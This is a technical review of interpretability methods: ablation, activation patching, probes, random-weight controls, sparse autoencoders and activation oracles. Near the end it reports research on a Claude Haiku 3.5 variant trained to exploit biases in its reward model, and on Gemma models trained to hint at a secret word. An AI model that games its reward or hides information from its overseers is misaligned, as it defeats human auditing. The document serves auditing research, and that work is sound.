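McGrath and colleagues described this as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues reply that nothing switches on to repair the damage. A single ablation cannot distinguish a backup that starts up when the signal disappears from a component that was pushing against the signal all along, so they changed the signal gradually. They gave four chat models pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons per model that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons step by step from their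 value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. A backup would stay flat until the signal had gone and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines,

contribution = baseline + γλ

where λ is the position on the scale from 1 to −1. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 components, and for 52 of these it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 "counterweights", because they respond against the signal. One neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 to the verdict in a normal run and +3.9 once the signal had been weakened and then strongly reversed. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

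This is good evidence against a backup that switches on, at least for these components. Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. They also did not test whole attention layers, as McGrath and colleagues did. Their closest test was on individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Whether the explanation is a backup or a counterweight, an ablation that changes little is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the ablated component. It helps to vary the strength of the edit and record how later components respond.

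### When a patch opens a dormant pathway

Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first hidden number, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is always zero. Only the third, h₃, passes the input on. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would have given the same output, but v does not involve h₃. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the edit, and the edit changes the output through h₂.

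They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone not yet named. The model has to pick the name that occurred only once, here "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes the order of the names. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. Patching along the direction they found in the hidden activations of one MLP closed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. But patching the MLP's entire activation had a small opposite effect (−8%).

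This MLP turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction they found in the residual stream fell much less under the same check, from 140.7% of the gap closed to 127.5%. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

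Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, even the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part. Removing this part shrinks (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead patch along the whole line it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one. The output is then 5 again, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes. The output depends on the hidden numbers only through 2h₂ + h₃, so the connected part of any direction lies along the same line. We therefore can't use this tiny network to test whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that the network's "faithful" and "illusory" directions swap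 roles if one rotates the hidden layer.

Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP changed only about 4% of the model's answers, compared with 70% or more for the residual stream, and they took this as a failure to find anything. But a patch can lower the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, closing half the gap to 0.5, without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial effects still matter because GPT-2 spreads this signal over several components, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

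More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and in their view an intervention that uses this variation reveals something about distributed representations. The −8% matters more than the word, because if swapping the MLP's whole activation does not move the answer the intended way, the MLP is probably not passing on the order of the names in ordinary runs. It could instead contain two signals about the order that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. Comparing a patch along a direction with a patch of the whole component takes little extra work, and a large mismatch is a reason for suspicion.

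### When no input would produce the edited activation

In the two-number example, patching produced (7.4, 3.2), although the first number was 5 in both original runs. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce such unnatural activations for almost any shape the natural ones can form. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations in language models with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

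An unnatural activation can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, because the network then computes what it would have computed anyway. Grant and colleagues call an edit "pernicious" if it triggers a computation that the network never performs on real inputs but that happens to give the expected answer. Such an edit is acceptable to someone who only wants to control the output, but not to someone who wants to describe the network's own mechanism. As a partial remedy, they penalize edited activations for diverging from natural ones when searching for a direction. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate.

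However, an intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign that it works by the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then patched and steered the models. A successful intervention had worked by the wrong route if the answer flipped back when they switched the hidden pathways off. On one task, continuing "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", two common distance measures identified the wrong-route successes with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46. An AUC below 0.5 means that these successes were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

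Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in those layers to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test identified wrong-route successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the test was often close to chance.

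Trained directions are especially risky. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task, in models with the easily visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In the unaltered models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the search's successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the most obvious directions.

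The 0.8% rate suggests that crude failures are rare, but the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which all neurons stayed in range. Liu and Chen also edited only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions than inside an MLP. The 0.8% rate therefore doesn't settle the dispute about GPT-2's MLP.

### Decodable information that the answers do not use

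*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that a network can carry information without using it, by comparing probes with models' own answers. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B) and their post-trained versions. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues.

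The first task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. There were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of the prompt, and took the model's own judgement from the probabilities it gave to the answers "AI" and "human". The score for both is

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives −1. A model that simply favours the answer "human" for every text does not get a negative d′, because the AUC depends only on how it ranks the texts. A negative score means that human texts tend to look more AI-like to the model than AI texts do.

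The median probe scored 1.35 on chats, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. Word counts did at least as well, so most of this information was in the wording, but it was certainly available to the models. Their answers hardly reflected it. Many of their scores were near zero, and some were clearly negative, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 on newspaper segments.

With the same prompt, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six models was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the change was −0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline is therefore a tendency across models that does not hold for each one. The scores describe graded preferences, since most models gave nearly every text the same yes-or-no answer.

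Post-training mostly helped on the second task, which was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The highest possible d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
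| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In the Apertus base model, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but ranking them by the model's own answers did worse than chance. The two Gemma base models provide weaker evidence because they gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

The probe scores don't quite support Laubrock's conclusion that the base models represent the truth of these statements and misread it. Every statement in the set is negated, so a statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe could score 4.54 by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the result, even if the network never took the "not" into account. Another of Laubrock's results supports this explanation. Probes trained on statements without negation ranked the negated ones in the wrong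 order in the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus (−1.28 and −1.43), and in the right order after fine-tuning (0.69 and 3.05). The information needed for the right answer was decodable, and the base models did not use it properly when answering, but they may never have combined it with the negation.

### Where post-training makes the difference

A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture, so Laubrock could combine the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other, a technique called stitching. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and its fine-tuned version scored −0.04. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the score was 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50. The decline therefore comes from the early layers. In OLMo 2, it built up over roughly the first 14 layers. For negated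 statements, the improvement depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 in both models.

Some combined models did better or worse than both models they came from. So stitching shows which weights are enough to transfer the difference, but not where the network computes it.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Laubrock patched activations from one version of a model into the other. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations for the words of the textbook summary made little difference (−0.11). Giving it the base model's activations for the question and answer cue after the summary raised its score to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. The opposite patch lowered the base model's score to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. But in the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the summary itself also accounted for part of the difference.

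Laubrock traced the improvement on negated statements in four models. In all four, from about the middle of the network onwards, the improvement came from activations at the positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations also contributed. Patching these at layer 12 in OLMo 2 transferred 82% of the improvement to the base model, while the maximum in the other three models ranged from 19% to 45%. "Misread" is therefore a fair description of authorship in OLMo 2, but for negation, fine-tuning also changed the information available to read.

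Steering added little evidence. Moving activations at the end of the prompt along the true–false direction shifted answers more than control directions did in the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus, but not in their base models. But Laubrock points out that this direction is the average difference between activations for true and false statements at the position that produces the answer, so the test largely repeats what the answers already show.

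A training experiment gives more direct evidence that a network can change how it uses information while the information stays about as decodable. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI. With correct labels, the model's answers scored 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. On the chats, training with correct labels made the answers worse than chance (−0.58), but a new probe could still decode authorship about as well as in the base model (1.32 versus 1.42).

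The likely reason is that some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. A probe fitted to news in the base model ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for those trained on random labels. Training had apparently connected the answers to information that the base model already carried, even where that information was misleading. The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so it is still unclear which training data caused it.

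## Would the method find the same thing in an untrained network?

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. As Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the analysis failed to correct for multiple comparisons. If a researcher tests 10,000 small volumes of the brain and accepts any link that would arise by chance 5% of the time, about 500 volumes will pass even if the scanner records only noise. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, such as 5% divided by the number of tests.

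The nearest equivalent of the salmon in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues used such networks to check saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network's output. They found that the maps could still look plausible when the weights were random.

Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a randomly initialised BERT and averaged each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. They then found the directions in which these averages varied most, and several correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05). A simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been fitted to. Some of the correlations may come from the salmon error, since there were many directions and layers to test, but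 the probe's success probably has a different cause.

### Why random networks give positive results

Unlike a dead salmon's brain, which holds no information about the photographs, a random network receives the whole sentence, and its layers tend to preserve much of the information in it. Suppose the initial activations, or embeddings, of "awful" and "lovely" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a random layer turns (a, b) into (2a − b, a + 3b). The results are (2, 1) and (−1, 3). A linear probe can still separate the two words, because the first number is larger than the second only for "awful".

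So the probe's result on the random BERT may be correct. Sentiment can be decoded from the activations because the words can be decoded from them. But this doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment. Comparing a trained network with random ones shows how much training has added to what the input and the architecture already provide.

Like any result from probes alone, this comparison measures how well information can be decoded, not whether the network uses it. Training might change later layers so that they use information that was just as decodable before training.

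### A test against random weights

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a number T that measures how well the finding fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the analysis on the trained network to get T_obs.
3. Re-initialise the network's weights B times. Each time, repeat the whole analysis, including fitting a new probe, to get a value T_b.
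4. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

They used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. A finding is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20. If one random network matches it, p is 2/21, or 0.095.

Sentiment probes fitted to each layer of trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences, all beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer differed significantly from the 20 random networks, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because a comparison with only 20 random networks is coarse.

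The results were better for grammar. Probes for parts of speech, fitted on 500 sentences, were most accurate in BERT's middle layers, and only in those layers did they beat probes fitted on the random networks. The effect sizes were substantially smaller when measured against random networks than against always guessing the most common label.

The last experiment was on the coordinates of world places, using Pythia-160M. Here Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted location far better than guessing (by about 100 standard deviations), so much of the apparent "world model" was there before any layer had processed the name. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the networks with random layers. (The R² values in the paper's text are unreliable, since it describes a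 change from 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease.)

The conclusion depends on what is randomised. If the control keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers, it shows only what the layers contribute, because the baseline already includes some of the effect of training. Randomising all the weights shows everything that training added. Shuffling the labels, which Méloux and colleagues list as another option, shows only whether the probe can fit noise.

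Some findings pass easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's raw activation dimensions and repeats the search on a copy of each model with random weights. On an AUC scale, the scores were:

| Model | Trained | Random weights | Concepts reaching 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
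| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random copies still reach 36% to 52% of the trained models' margin over chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random copy per model, so the p-value described above could not be lower than 1/2, but the gaps between the trained models and their random copies are large and occur in all three models.

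Méloux and colleagues call getting rid of dead-salmon results "a very low bar". A harm probe could pass this control even if the chat model never assessed whether a request was harmful. Training gives words with similar meanings similar embeddings, so a probe fitted to prompts about killing may also work on prompts about murder. That alone could make it do better than a probe on any random network. The control also can't distinguish between explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

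### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes need labels, so they find only concepts the researcher already had in mind. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the concepts the network itself uses. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, as long as only a few features are active at once.

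Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here f is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary's directions d₁ to d_m:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

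Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. The second penalty is smaller, so training favours a single entry for a combination that occurs often. Many newer versions limit the number of active entries directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

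This objective does not measure meaning. Researchers usually use language models to check whether an entry is "interpretable". For each entry, Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini was given the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the entry, and had to identify those. The entry's score is the share of texts the second copy classified correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

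A high score shows that someone can describe when the entry is active. It doesn't show that the network learned the concept or uses it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's mechanisms be open to refutation by targeted tests. A low score can refute a description, but an entry that responds only to the word "bank" would easily score high even in an untrained network, because a network can tell one word from another without training.

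### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions, and 32 entries could be active at a time.

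They did the same for three kinds of untrained model. The first was the Pythia model before its first training step. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix of the trained model with random numbers with the same mean and variance. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

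Heap and colleagues then scored 100 entries per dictionary. In their slightly different scoring task, a language model was given texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar for the trained and random models. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

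Earlier studies had found clearer differences. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the result for small models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its words are already sparse and meaningful. Any given word is absent from most sentences, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork can be common.

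They give a simple argument for why random layers would preserve this structure. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most of z is zero. A random layer that multiplies by W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The linear layer changes the directions but not the sparse list z, so an autoencoder can look for z after the layer just as well as before. Real layers are not purely linear, however, and in further experiments, small random networks with ReLU made even unstructured noise look somewhat sparser. Random layers may therefore create part of the sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or creating it matters more.

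Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each entry's activation spread over different tokens, expressed as entropy. An entry that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers combined words into more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction.

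The dictionaries may therefore have described the random networks correctly, as systems that pass on information about which word they received. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open problem to distinguish between structure in the input data, structure that reveals how the model processes that data, and patterns that exist mainly in the researcher's mind.

### Dictionaries with random parts

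Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, but restricted what each autoencoder could learn. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they did the same to the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated an entry. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

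The restricted dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones. In the main comparison, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores do not guarantee that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders.

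The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it a component of 0.6 along any useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. Versions with fully frozen parts often fell further behind full training. Frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. On reconstruction, the two frozen versions explained 58% and 60% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 79%, and the fully trained one 85%. But when predicting a concept from one entry, a frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will track a given concept by luck.

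In their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data, so the true features were known. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and produced each activation by adding up about 20 of them. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 entries and the right level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the true features, even when such features exist.

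Readable entries may not even require a second network. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the usual dictionary scores to units that transformers already contain and finds that they score nearly as well as sparse autoencoder entries.

### Do dictionaries make better probes?

If a dictionary isolates the concepts a network works with, probes built from its entries should have an advantage over probes on the ordinary activations, especially when data is scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether ChatGPT rather than a person wrote a text. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation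 differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared this probe with five kinds of probe on the ordinary activations.

The comparison imitates a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new examples. Adding dictionary probes to the options changed the choice for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC on new examples fell slightly. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain when there were few training examples or the classes were very unequal in size. In direct comparisons, dictionary probes did no better than ordinary linear probes when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on new kinds of input.

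This contradicted an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes. Their probes used each dictionary entry's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value on 60 datasets, the share on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When these could also use the whole prompt, through a learned weighting of its tokens, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from giving the dictionary probes more of the text.

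Dictionaries did provide useful clues. One entry that separated human from ChatGPT texts responded mainly to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They got the same clue from an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The dictionary was more convenient because descriptions of its entries were already available.

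These results are evidence against the usefulness of current dictionaries for probing, but only indirect evidence against the claim that their entries are real features. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a list of a network's true features might improve probes only a little.

### Checking the scores themselves

If restricted and fully trained dictionaries get similar scores, the scores may be too crude to show a difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. One requirement was that a dictionary's score not get worse as training proceeds.

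Two tests of dictionaries failed this check. The first takes a probe deliberately trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the dictionary entries most associated with gender are removed. The second removes the entries that matter most to the probe for one class and checks whether probes for other classes still work. When Chanin removed the top 500 entries, both scores fell during training, so an untrained dictionary scored higher than a trained one.

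Chanin also scored one dictionary five times with different random seeds to find the smallest meaningful difference between two scores. For predicting a concept from a single entry with SAEBench's original five datasets, that threshold was 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used the same test on the same layer of the same model and found a gap of 0.03. Averaging over three seeds makes their figure more precise than a single run, but the gap is still close to the smallest difference the test can detect. For interpretability scores, the threshold was 0.016, so their gap of 0.03 there probably reflects a small but real benefit of full training.

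The most reliable test used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.004 for single entries. It distinguished very different dictionaries throughout their training. It also detected some small differences among four variants of one design, but most of the other scores varied more with the random seed than with the design.

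## Can a written description of activations count as evidence?

Some newer tools give activations from the subject model to a second language model, the describer, which writes about them in ordinary sentences. The researcher doesn't have to choose a question in advance, as with a probe, or label features, as with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a model learns to describe activations

An activation oracle is a describer that answers questions. To make one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of the subject on about a million examples, each consisting of some activations, a question and the right answer. The oracle had to state, for example, whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before the ones that produced the activations. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v, and at that position the researchers changed the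 oracle's own activation h to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9).

This kind of training needs questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement with what Anthropic, where they developed the method, calls a round trip. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text, and a reconstructor, which sees only the text, tries to produce h again. Both start as copies of the subject, and training goes as follows:

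1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the subject's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. At this stage, reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor turns each description into an activation ĥ.
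3. Each description earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the reward is −0.08.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that earn high rewards, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its error. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance. The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The first step gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from that style.

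In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the joke. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". But the description also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims are common and do not become rarer with training. Claims are more often true when they concern the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens.

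### Guessing instead of reading

Suppose an oracle receives a subject model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and correctly names Paris. It may have read "Paris" from the activations, which would show that the subject model had recalled the city. Or it may have recovered only the words "Eiffel Tower" and supplied the city from its own knowledge, in which case we would learn nothing about the subject model beyond the text we gave it.

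Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) checked whether common tests can tell these cases apart by giving the same model only the text (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, Llama-3.1-8B was right 64% of the time from the text alone. A describer trained from the same model also scored 64% from the activations, and an untrained one scored 38%. With another model, Ministral-8B, answering from the text alone was more accurate than using either describer.

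Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. This method averaged 64%, while the trained describer averaged 61% reading the same layer. A describer could therefore pass these tests by reconstructing the prompt.

Activations can help more on other tasks. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle given the activations of the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. With only the last token's activation, the oracle scored 1.26. Both oracle scores are low, and Bauer and colleagues warn that the language models that grade such answers are inconsistent.

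### Facts planted in the subject

Researchers can train a fact into the subject, leave it out of the text, and check whether the describer reports it. The describer can't have read the fact in the text, but the test covers only the kinds of fact that researchers choose to plant.

Li and colleagues invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and so on, and gave the describer activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Averaged over six attributes, the trained describer's accuracy was:

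| Which model had learned the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the subject | 0.00 |
| Subject and describer | 0.24 |
| Only the describer | 0.27 |

The describer did no better when the subject could answer the questions than when it couldn't. In the last two rows, each question had at most ten possible answers, so a describer that had only learned the list would score at least 0.10 by guessing. But a linear probe on the activations of the subject that could answer averaged only 0.25, so those activations may have contained little about these facts. If so, no describer could have done well.

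Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results with their more broadly trained oracles. On their own version of this test, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% for open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They also used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had never seen activations from these altered models, so it must have read some of this information rather than remembered it. However, on one of three secret-keeping tasks, having the subject complete a phrase such as "The secret is" still worked better than the oracle.

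A more elaborate test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why the model behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Given descriptions of the model's activations, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data. Some of the descriptions named the study.

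But their verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study. It might have supplied this knowledge itself, as in the last row of the table. One result is evidence against this. Verbalizers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but did not mention the scoring system, so what they wrote depended on which activations they received.

### Knowing when to trust an answer

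Oracles usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, testing four oracles on secret words. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. If the auditor could list the possible words, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best estimate came from how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

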